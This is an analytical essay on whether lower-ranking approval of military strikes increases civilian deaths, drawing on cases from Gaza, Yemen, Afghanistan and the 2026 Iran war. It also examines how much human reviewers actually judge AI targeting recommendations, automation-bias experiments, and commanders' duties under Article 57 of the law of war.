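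The closest earlier comparison is the 2014 war, which lasted about seven weeks. A UN commission counted more than 6,000 Israeli air strikes and 2,251 Palestinian deaths, 1,462 of them civilians. In the first seven weeks of the 2023 war, Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza, and the Gazan health authorities counted about 15,000 dead. Both the bombing and the total number of deaths were several times greater than in 2014. Deaths per strike can't be compared fairly, because one strike may use several munitions and the health authorities' count doesn't separate fighters from civilians.

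The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods. It called the war unprecedented and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's practice of hiding among civilians, and its tunnels. Some of these differences from 2014 would have raised the death toll regardless of who approved the strikes.

Several other things also changed within days. The Times found that the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets and turned to software that recommends new ones. Officers often estimated the number of civilians from mobile phone use across a neighbourhood instead of watching the building itself, as they had before. Some strikes went ahead hours after anyone had last located the target.

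In Gaza, the high command's permissive limit of 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking fighter probably mattered more than the rank of the officers who applied it. A general who accepted that limit would have approved many of the same strikes as a major, but more slowly. Delegation still mattered, because a few generals could not have reviewed the thousands of strikes that mid-ranking officers approved under their new authority.

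Israel began tightening some of the rules in early November 2023. The Times reported that it halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger to kill a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat. If mid-ranking officers kept approving these strikes, comparing strikes from before and after the change would help separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the approver's rank. The army has not published the records needed for this comparison. It also began conserving ammunition at about the same time, which could also have affected the number of civilians killed.

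### American strikes after February 2025

American strikes also increased after Pete Hegseth relaxed the approval requirements in February 2025. New America, a research group in Washington, counted about ten US strikes in Somalia in 2024 and more than a hundred in 2025. If the error rate stayed the same, the increase in strikes alone would be expected to kill about ten times as many people wrongly. It is hard to establish whether it did, because few investigators can reach the areas that al-Shabaab controls.

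There are better figures for Yemen. In March 2025 the United States began a campaign against the Houthis, the movement that controls the capital. Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, told reporters that the president had delegated authority through Hegseth to the operational commander, and that this allowed a faster tempo. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets over 52 days, and Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths, compared with at least 258 from all American action in Yemen between 2002 and 2024.

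Two attacks, on a fuel port and on a detention centre holding African migrants, account for more than half of the 224 deaths. Because a port does not move, a senior headquarters has time to study a planned strike on one. The campaign also attacked more kinds of target than Joe Biden's strikes on the Houthis had. The rise in deaths therefore followed both a presidential decision to fight a larger war and the decision to delegate.

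The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was larger still. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Just Security's *The Dangers of Hegseth's "Warfighter" Ethos* (2026) argues that this speed and scale, together with weaker safeguards, raised the risk of error. That is plausible, but it concerns the conditions in which people approve strikes and does not establish who approved them or whether the approvers' rank had changed.

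Some deaths in that war had little to do with approval. In October 2026, members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the deaths of five civilians at a wedding party in Kuhestak on 1 September. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), cites a Washington Post report that US aircraft fired six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. The Pentagon had not accepted responsibility. If the report is right, an approver at any level could have prevented the deaths only by learning of the wedding and judging that the strike could wait.

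In Iraq, Gaza and Yemen, the leaders who delegated approval also chose to accept more harm, attack more kinds of target or fight at a faster pace. Even better death counts would not separate the effect of delegation from the effects of those choices. Investigations of single strikes can sometimes establish what the approver knew and who else had better information.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. Afghan troops had asked for help against a different building, held by the Taliban. The American special forces major who approved the attack was on the ground but could not see the building the gunship was about to hit.

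US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that the crew took off early because they thought troops were under fire, and left without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. A satellite link then failed, so they could not receive the list in the air. After the aircraft moved away from its planned position to avoid a suspected missile, the coordinates for the Taliban building pointed its sensors at an open field. The crew looked around for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital.

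About a minute before firing, the aircrew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that the people who requested the strike and those who carried it out had not taken appropriate steps to verify the target.

Opponents of delegation can fairly cite Kunduz, where a major approved the attack while a higher headquarters had the information that would have stopped it. But that headquarters also had the target's coordinates and did not notice that they matched an entry on its list. To prevent the attack, someone had to compare the coordinates with the list, and needed more than a minute to do it. That check did not require high rank, and a four-star general who approved the strike without it would have made the same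 mistake as the major.

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American analysts expected another attack and used several drones to follow a white Toyota for about eight hours. The commander of the strike cell approved the strike. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine others, seven of them children. The target had been misidentified (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

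Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and found no breach of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts had expected a bomber in a white Toyota, so they mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though Said thought people could easily have missed the child at the time.

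The strike cell had hours of video and several analysts, which is roughly what advocates of higher approval want an approver to have. But nobody in the cell had the job of arguing that the driver was harmless, and Said recommended adding people to do that. A more senior approver might not have filled that role either. Three days after the strike, Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the country's most senior officer, called it "righteous", which suggests that the same evidence had persuaded senior leaders too.

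### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) puts the dead at 157 to 168, including at least 123 children. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016.

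Nobody has published the name or rank of the officer who approved the strike, but the available accounts point to senior levels of command. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. An earlier CNN report, as summarised by Common Dreams, said officials had received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

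How the building was listed is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, quotes a person familiar with the strike as saying that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told reporters that the database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Both could be true if the list gave the building's use as well as its owner, but the public has not seen the list.

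In 2019 an American government analyst recorded that the site had changed, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a military target after that, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Kaine. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that officials had used images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Yet commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, so either the military's images were older or poorer than those, or nobody looked at them closely.

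The commanders could therefore have known that the intelligence was old without knowing what was wrong with it, but its age alone should have made them check. The school was a fixed target, so the risk of losing it could not justify haste. The hurry came from the plan, since the White House wanted an overwhelming first blow and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A junior officer who doubted one target could hardly have delayed the strike, but a senior commander could have moved it to the second day. If CNN's sources are right, the approvers were senior enough to do this but did not.

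Cuts had removed staff who might have caught the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists checks that US forces had added in recent years, including several sources of intelligence for each target and teams that advise on where civilians are. Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that no such specialist had reviewed Minab. The review was routine but not compulsory. The officials could not say whether it would have raised questions about the school, so the cuts are not a proven cause of the mistake.

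Minab is thus poor evidence against delegation. It was a planned strike on a fixed site, in a campaign that the top of the chain of command had pushed to go faster, and the mistake had been in a database for years. The case instead suggests a problem with high-level approval, since a senior commander with a thousand targets to approve may give each one less thought than a captain with only one that day.

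These conclusions could change when the Pentagon publishes its findings. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April 2026. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December. For now, most of what is known about the approval comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want another office to be blamed.

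In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also said in its non-binding report that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". An outdated database would not by itself support so harsh a judgement, but the judgement is fair if commanders knew that the data was out of date.

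### Ganjgal and the cost of refusing

On 8 September 2009, fighters ambushed Afghan soldiers and their American trainers as they walked towards Ganjgal, a village in eastern Afghanistan. The trainers repeatedly radioed for artillery, but officers at an Army battalion headquarters a few miles away allowed a few early rounds and then refused most of the requests. Helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans and at least eight Afghans died.

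An investigation by an Army colonel and a Marine colonel concluded that negligence at the battalion headquarters had contributed directly to the deaths. The battalion's senior leaders were absent from the operations centre, and those on duty did not understand how bad the fight was. Many people blamed a directive issued two months earlier by General Stanley McChrystal, who by then commanded all NATO forces in Afghanistan. It restricted air strikes and artillery near houses, but expressly let commanders protect their troops when they had no other option.

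Captain William Swenson, who had called for much of the fire, complained to the investigators that people far from the fighting had second-guessed him. His complaint is a good argument for trusting the person at the scene, but the officers who refused him were only at battalion level, so delegating approval from a general to a battalion would have changed nothing. Swenson needed either authority of his own or a better-run headquarters.

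No one can be sure that more artillery would have saved the men at Ganjgal, or how many villagers it might have killed. McChrystal's restrictions were meant to reduce civilian deaths. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 359 civilian deaths to air attacks in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although the number of foreign troops rose in between. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon, concluded in 2013 that efforts to reduce them had not exposed coalition troops to more danger overall. That overall finding doesn't rule out disasters such as Ganjgal, but it suggests that refusing to fire leads to fewer deaths than soldiers who remember such disasters tend to believe.

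The Afghan figures also show that armed forces can cut civilian deaths without moving approval to a higher level. McChrystal mainly changed the conditions for firing near houses, and officers at many levels had to apply them.

### Records that would answer the question

Armed forces could learn much more from their own records than outsiders can from yearly totals. For each strike request, including those that commanders refused, a useful record would contain the approver's rank, the expected military benefit, the estimate of civilian harm, the age of the images used, the hours of video used, and a later finding about who died. Analysts could then compare similar strikes approved at different levels of command.

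A simple comparison would mislead because generals tend to receive the most dangerous requests, so their strikes might kill more civilians even if they judged better. One remedy is to compare strikes just above and just below the casualty estimate that sends a request to a general. If requests with an estimate of ten or more deaths go to a general and the rest stay with a colonel, a strike with an estimate of nine is probably much like one with an estimate of ten. If the strikes estimated at nine turned out much deadlier than those estimated at ten, the level of approval would be the likely reason. An unusual number of estimates of nine, and hardly any of ten, would suggest that staff were lowering their estimates to keep the decision with the colonel.

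A force could also test whether senior officers would catch junior officers' mistakes. It would take one in 20 of the strikes that junior officers had approved and give the original file to a senior officer who did not know how the strike had turned out. If the senior officers would have refused many of the strikes that later proved to be mistakes, and few of the others, requiring their approval would be worth some delay. The test itself would not delay any strikes. Reviewing refused requests in the same way would help show whether senior officers are also better at recognising strikes that should go ahead, provided that someone had recorded what the target did next.

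The number of strikes would limit what anyone could learn. Suppose 1 percent of strikes approved by generals kill someone wrongly, and 2 percent of those approved by colonels do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, analysts would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind. The coalition carried out roughly 35,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria, more than enough for this comparison. In Somalia, at a hundred strikes a year, it would take about 23 years to collect enough for just one of the two groups.

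Rare disasters make death totals especially unreliable. One wrong entry among more than 13,000 targets in Iran led to the deaths at Minab. Another campaign of the same size, with the same approvers and habits, might have had no such strike, or three. Comparing how often strikes hit the wrong target is safer than comparing how many people died.

Who died is the hardest fact to establish. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq for the New York Times Magazine in 2017, and found that one in five had killed civilians. That was more than 31 times the rate implied by the coalition's own figures. If the undercount stayed constant, researchers could still compare deaths before and after approval authority moved down. But if a strike cell gains the power to approve strikes and also writes the first report on their results, the undercount may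 grow at the same time.

Even the Minab strike has not had a full review. Cohen's sources said that Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always examine all the intelligence after such a prominent strike, but that nobody had ordered them to do so by early July 2026. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that step.

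## Whether the approver still judges when software proposes the target

During the 2026 war with Iran, US commanders approved strikes with the help of decision-support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets. Without such software, analysts usually bring the approver a target they found themselves, and the approver can ask them why they chose it. A decision-support system combines data from many sensors, proposes a target and a weapon to use against it, and displays the proposal on a screen for someone to accept or reject. Project Shrike does this for single artillery missions, and larger systems do it for a whole campaign.

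The approver can refuse what the software proposes but can't consider options it left out. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left and whose screen shows one building, highlighted by the software. The software has narrowed the choice before the commander has weighed any alternatives. Staff officers filter options too, but a commander can ask them what else they considered.

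### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video for possible militant hideouts. According to Klare, it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can also identify the unit best placed to strike a target and suggest a munition and a direction of attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders previously consulted eight or nine systems to do this.

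In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Maven. Commanders could then ask for a list of one type of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. This comparison of output doesn't show how many of those 2,000 had been checking one another's work. They also write that in the Iran war, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. The software can therefore speed up approval at a high level as well as equip a junior officer to approve strikes.

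Officers supposedly reviewed every target in Iran before ordering a strike. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that such reviews could become a formality because people rely on the machine's output. Nobody has published how long the reviews took or how many targets the officers refused. The error at the school in Minab doesn't settle whether the reviews were a formality, since officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

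### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of approval in name only comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that the army used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian published the same testimony and reported that the database had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

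According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man. Another, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, handled dozens of targets a day and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

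The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the magazine's claim that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. On a list of 37,000, that would be about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male could catch women listed by mistake, but not a male police officer or aid worker wrongly listed as a fighter.

Israel's military, the IDF, rejected this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A later IDF statement said it was "completely false" that its systems autonomously select targets for attack.

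These denials leave the main allegation largely unanswered. Abraham's sources described people who approved a machine's suggestions almost automatically, not a machine that attacked by itself. A directive that requires independent examination does not establish how long analysts spent on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what happened after the machine's initial assessment. The army could help answer that by publishing review times and refusal rates.

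Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They may well be right about who made the important decision, but that does not contradict an officer who says he spent 20 seconds on each name. If commanders had already decided that the software's confidence was good enough, the officers below them had little left to check.

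Further checks may also have followed the ones Abraham describes. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites media reports that when Habsora, a related Israeli system, recommended targets, an analyst confirmed each one and a commander then approved or rejected it. A second check helps only if the commander has time and information that the analyst lacked.

### Volume and tempo in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week from drone and camera video, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which ones are worth scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter for human judgement. The article argues that such safeguards can remain in name after they have stopped working, because there are too many targets for anyone to review and attacks happen too quickly.

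The article calls Ukraine an empirical test of how much control people keep, but it reports no review times, refusals or errors by people using Avengers. It says rubber-stamping has already happened in other wars, including the one in Gaza. Its argument about how volume affects people is plausible, but it gives good evidence of the volume and hardly any of the effect.

Its recommendation is more useful. For each kind of mission, a force would write down whether people are in, on or out of the loop, and what it gains and loses by that choice. People would approve each attack only when decisions are slower and the stakes are high. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, by contrast, is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Admitting that nobody approves these attacks individually is better than having an exhausted operator press a button 300 times a night,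 because commanders then know that they have to rely on limits on the weapon as safeguards.

### The time available for each target

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, so seven people would have to work around the clock to finish in a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours.

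| Targets | At ten minutes each | At 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about the first day in Iran) | 167 hours | 6 hours |
| 12,000 (a peak week for Avengers) | 2,000 hours | 67 hours |
| 37,000 (the reported Lavender list) | 6,167 hours | 206 hours |

The ten-minute figure is invented, and ten minutes is far too short for a building that nobody has studied. Even so, the total hours are modest for an army. Fifty people working 40 hours a week could give ten minutes to everything Avengers identifies. Ukraine is short of people, but its forces attack only some of what the software finds. Fifty Israeli analysts working eight-hour days could have given ten minutes to everyone on the Lavender list in about 15 days. If analysts spent 20 seconds on each person instead, the volume alone did not force them to, because somebody had decided how many people to assign and how quickly to finish.

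If one general had to approve every target, reviewing 1,000 in a day without sleeping would leave 86 seconds for each. At that pace, senior approval also becomes a formality unless deputies share the work.

Much of the review of the first day's targets in Iran may have happened long before the strikes. *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described months and in some cases years of planning against those targets. An approver who already has a thorough file may need only a few minutes to check whether anything has changed, but that check requires a recent image.

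A large supply of targets may also lead approvers to check only whether a strike is allowed and stop asking whether it is worth doing. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 in a day. The law permits but doesn't require attacks on lawful targets, and forces have often held back, partly because they couldn't attack everything. Once they can, Shereshevsky argues, practice moves closer to the legal limit even if every strike is lawful.

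Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany explore one remedy, a presumption that a strike proposed with such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. He concedes that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject even good advice from a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of aversion. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The US Navy's investigation made the narrower finding that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting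 a civilian code, while the crew reported that it was descending to attack.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first large experiment on this in a military setting, with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then received advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

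In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

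Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

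The study cautiously credits military education for the difference in automation bias. But the groups also differed in when they took the test, the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, and in how well they did in the practice rounds. The public got 52 percent right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had more reason to take advice than the cadets, who got 77 percent right. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

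They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust, probably exaggerates distrust. For cadets, it covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which they had an AI adviser (236 cadets did five easier trials each, with an AI adviser in 44 percent of them). It therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

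The largest study with military participants is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detail about the recommendation removed the gap. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he does not give the size of the gap in his summary and warns against relying on a single study.

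This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It is weaker evidence that they judge recommendations well, because someone who approves nearly everything from both sources would also show no preference for the machine. More detail could make people more willing to approve recommendations, whether good or bad.

A smaller Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found hardly any effect in either direction. The researchers showed trainee officers 12 short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried AI-style labels, which were sometimes wrong. In one set, correct decisions ranged only from 76 percent with wrong labels to 79 percent with right ones. The first round had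 54 participants and clear images. The researchers then blurred the images for another 27, expecting the labels to matter more, but still found no significant effect.

Most of the mistakes came in films where the person might be carrying an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. Correct labels could have helped there, but the trainees do not seem to have relied on them. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

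### Why the experiments do not refute the Gaza accounts

The experiments and the testimony from Gaza mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The experiments concern automation bias, which is a habit of mind, while Abraham's sources described a policy that let officers adopt the software's list without examining it. Under such a policy, even a sceptical officer might approve a name every 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish bias from policy, and they hold senior people at fault if they write procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves.

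Participants in the experiments were also under less pressure than officers in a war. Nobody in the Australian or West Point studies had to get through dozens of real targets a day for weeks, or faced a commander who wanted more strikes. One officer who used Lavender said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that it was easier because the machine "did it coldly".

Accurate software can also make approvers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, mostly of non-military research, which found that people made more errors of this kind with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen 200 good nominations in a row has less reason to look hard at the next one. Better software could therefore propose fewer wrong targets while the approver catches a smaller share of them.

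### Surveys of officers and the missing comparison

Several surveys have asked officers about military AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students are typically lieutenant colonels and colonels. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a described system at once to see which ones change people's answers. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. In a Brookings article, Lushenko describes varying nine attributes of AI-enhanced weapons in the same way.

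A more worrying finding, from *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), is that officers can approve technologies they don't trust. If so, an officer's scepticism doesn't guarantee a refusal. But approving the use of a kind of technology in a survey is different from approving a strike that may kill people.

Many researchers have assumed that junior personnel will trust AI more than their seniors do. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow tested this assumption on cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of work finds trust in AI in principle, along with conservative views about how forces should use and oversee it.

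None of these studies compares levels of command on the same task, so any claim that colonels resist a machine's bad suggestions better or worse than lieutenants do is a guess. The West Point experiment compares future officers with civilians and leaves sergeants, mid-career officers and senior officers to later research. The officers in Lushenko's study gave opinions about systems but did not check targets.

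### Does the software equip a junior soldier?

Advocates of delegation can argue that Maven gives a lieutenant the picture that only a large headquarters used to have, and the West Point results suggest that young officers can use advice from such software sensibly. If a lieutenant can see what a general sees, one of the main reasons for sending the request up the chain of command is weaker.

However, the cadets did well on a task where they could check the answer themselves. In the harder rounds, the researchers hid one of the aircraft's three distinguishing features, so the cadets couldn't verify the advice by eye. The researchers left those rounds out when they measured automation bias. An officer looking at a building that software has proposed as a target often can't verify the advice by eye either. The screen may show a roof and a label, but the officer needs to know who lives there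 and how old the label is.

When the lieutenant and the general look at the same screen, they also see the same mistakes, much as every approver of the Belgrade embassy strike relied on the same wrong identification. The lieutenant has an advantage when he or she knows something from outside the system, such as what a patrol saw that morning, while the general has the advantage of a staff who can check other sources.

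Software doesn't always reduce approval to a formality, either. Participants in the experiments often kept their own answers, and the Israeli personnel became more cautious with software when more civilians were at risk. Approval becomes a formality when the approver can't find out anything that would justify a refusal, or has orders not to look, and this can happen to a general as easily as to a sergeant.

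### Working conditions that matter more than rank

A force could limit how many targets each person approves. An officer who spends ten minutes on each target can review at most 72 in a 12-hour shift without a break. If the software proposes more targets than the available approvers can review, the rest should wait, and commanders can decide whether to add approvers or accept fewer strikes.

Approvers also need information that did not come through the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the analyst and the commander must understand why a model chose a target and how it calculated its certainty, and that other intelligence should normally confirm the identification. The Israeli army has said, either publicly or to RUSI's sources, that it wants a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. Such a match means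 little unless the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing Habsora's. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before receiving advice, which may partly explain why so few followed it when it was wrong.

An approver must also be able to refuse without suffering for it, and accurate software makes this difficult. Suppose 1,000 nominations include ten wrong ones. A careful approver catches eight, but also refuses 5 percent of the 990 good targets, or about 50. About 50 of the 58 refusals would then be mistakes. A commander who saw only those numbers might think the approver obstructive, although the eight correct refusals may have saved dozens of lives. Rank helps, because a colonel can usually refuse more safely than a sergeant. A commander can give a junior approver some of the same protection by sending disputed refusals to another reviewer instead of overruling them on the spot.

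People can't learn how far to trust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. Maven can use damage reports to produce new target lists, and the same reports should go back to whoever approved the strike. Since real errors may be rare and hard to confirm, a force could also plant false nominations in exercises, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and record who catches them. Giving lieutenants, colonels and generals the same nominations and the same amount of time would provide the comparison between levels of command that the published experiments lack.

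## Who is responsible for a delegated strike

An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing each name that software proposes has still approved every strike that follows. If one of those strikes kills the wrong person, the officer may be held responsible, and so may the commanders who decided that 20 seconds was enough. Both have duties under the law of war, but it can be much harder to hold the commanders liable.

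### Article 57 and the junior commander

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under its text, as set out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. According to Just Security, the United States still treats Article 57 as customary law, which binds states through general practice.

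Article 57 sets no minimum rank. Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, describes how delegates at the conference that adopted the protocol disagreed sharply over commanders' responsibilities. Some thought the wording too vague for a rule whose violation can be a serious war crime under another article, since people should be able to tell in advance whether a criminal law applies to them. Switzerland worried that the wording would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally belonged to senior ones. When it ratified the protocol in 1982, it entered a reservation that made the duties "binding only on battalion or group commanders and higher echelons".

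The Red Cross's legal commentary, *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987), takes the opposite view. In a passage that Gaudreau quotes, it reports that a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where even a junior commander may have to make grave decisions about civilians. It concludes that the high command must train junior commanders to make such decisions. Most of the people who wrote it had attended the conference in the Red Cross delegation, so they knew the debates well but were not neutral about them. Gaudreau feared that the Swiss reservation considerably narrowed the range of people bound by the article, though she notes that another jurist, Maurice Aubert, thought the reservation fully justified.

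Switzerland withdrew the reservation on 17 June 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005). Gaudreau examined 13 states' declarations on commanders' decisions, and only Switzerland's had set a limit by rank. The others mostly wanted courts to judge commanders on the information reasonably available at the time. The better reading today is therefore that the duties in Article 57 belong to whoever makes the decision, including a lieutenant who has been given the authority to approve strikes.

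The Swiss version would, oddly, have let an army escape these duties by delegating an attack to a company commander. But Switzerland had a point about fairness, because a platoon leader under fire can check far less than a headquarters with an hour to spare. The article requires only what is feasible. That limit should not let a headquarters lower the standard by delegating decisions to someone without a drone or a lawyer. The officers who planned the operation have the same duties, and they could have made the checks themselves or supplied the means to make them.

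Article 57 also requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The text does not specify who must do this. Britain declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. The Red Cross commentary includes those who carry out the attack. Gaudreau finds the two views compatible. An ordinary soldier who realises that the target is clearly not military should hold fire, but could hardly be expected to weigh the civilian harm against an advantage that only headquarters understands.

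### Mistakes and crimes

Quéguiner writes that each link in a chain of decisions has its own level of liability. Intelligence staff answer for unreliable information, and decision-makers answer for misusing reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

"Liability" in this sense covers much more than criminal guilt. The ICRC's list of the gravest war crimes includes launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer who was merely careless may have breached Article 57 without committing that crime, and the state is responsible for the breach. The US military disciplined 16 people after the Kunduz hospital attack and nobody after the Kabul drone strike, and it brought no criminal charges over either.

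### Command responsibility

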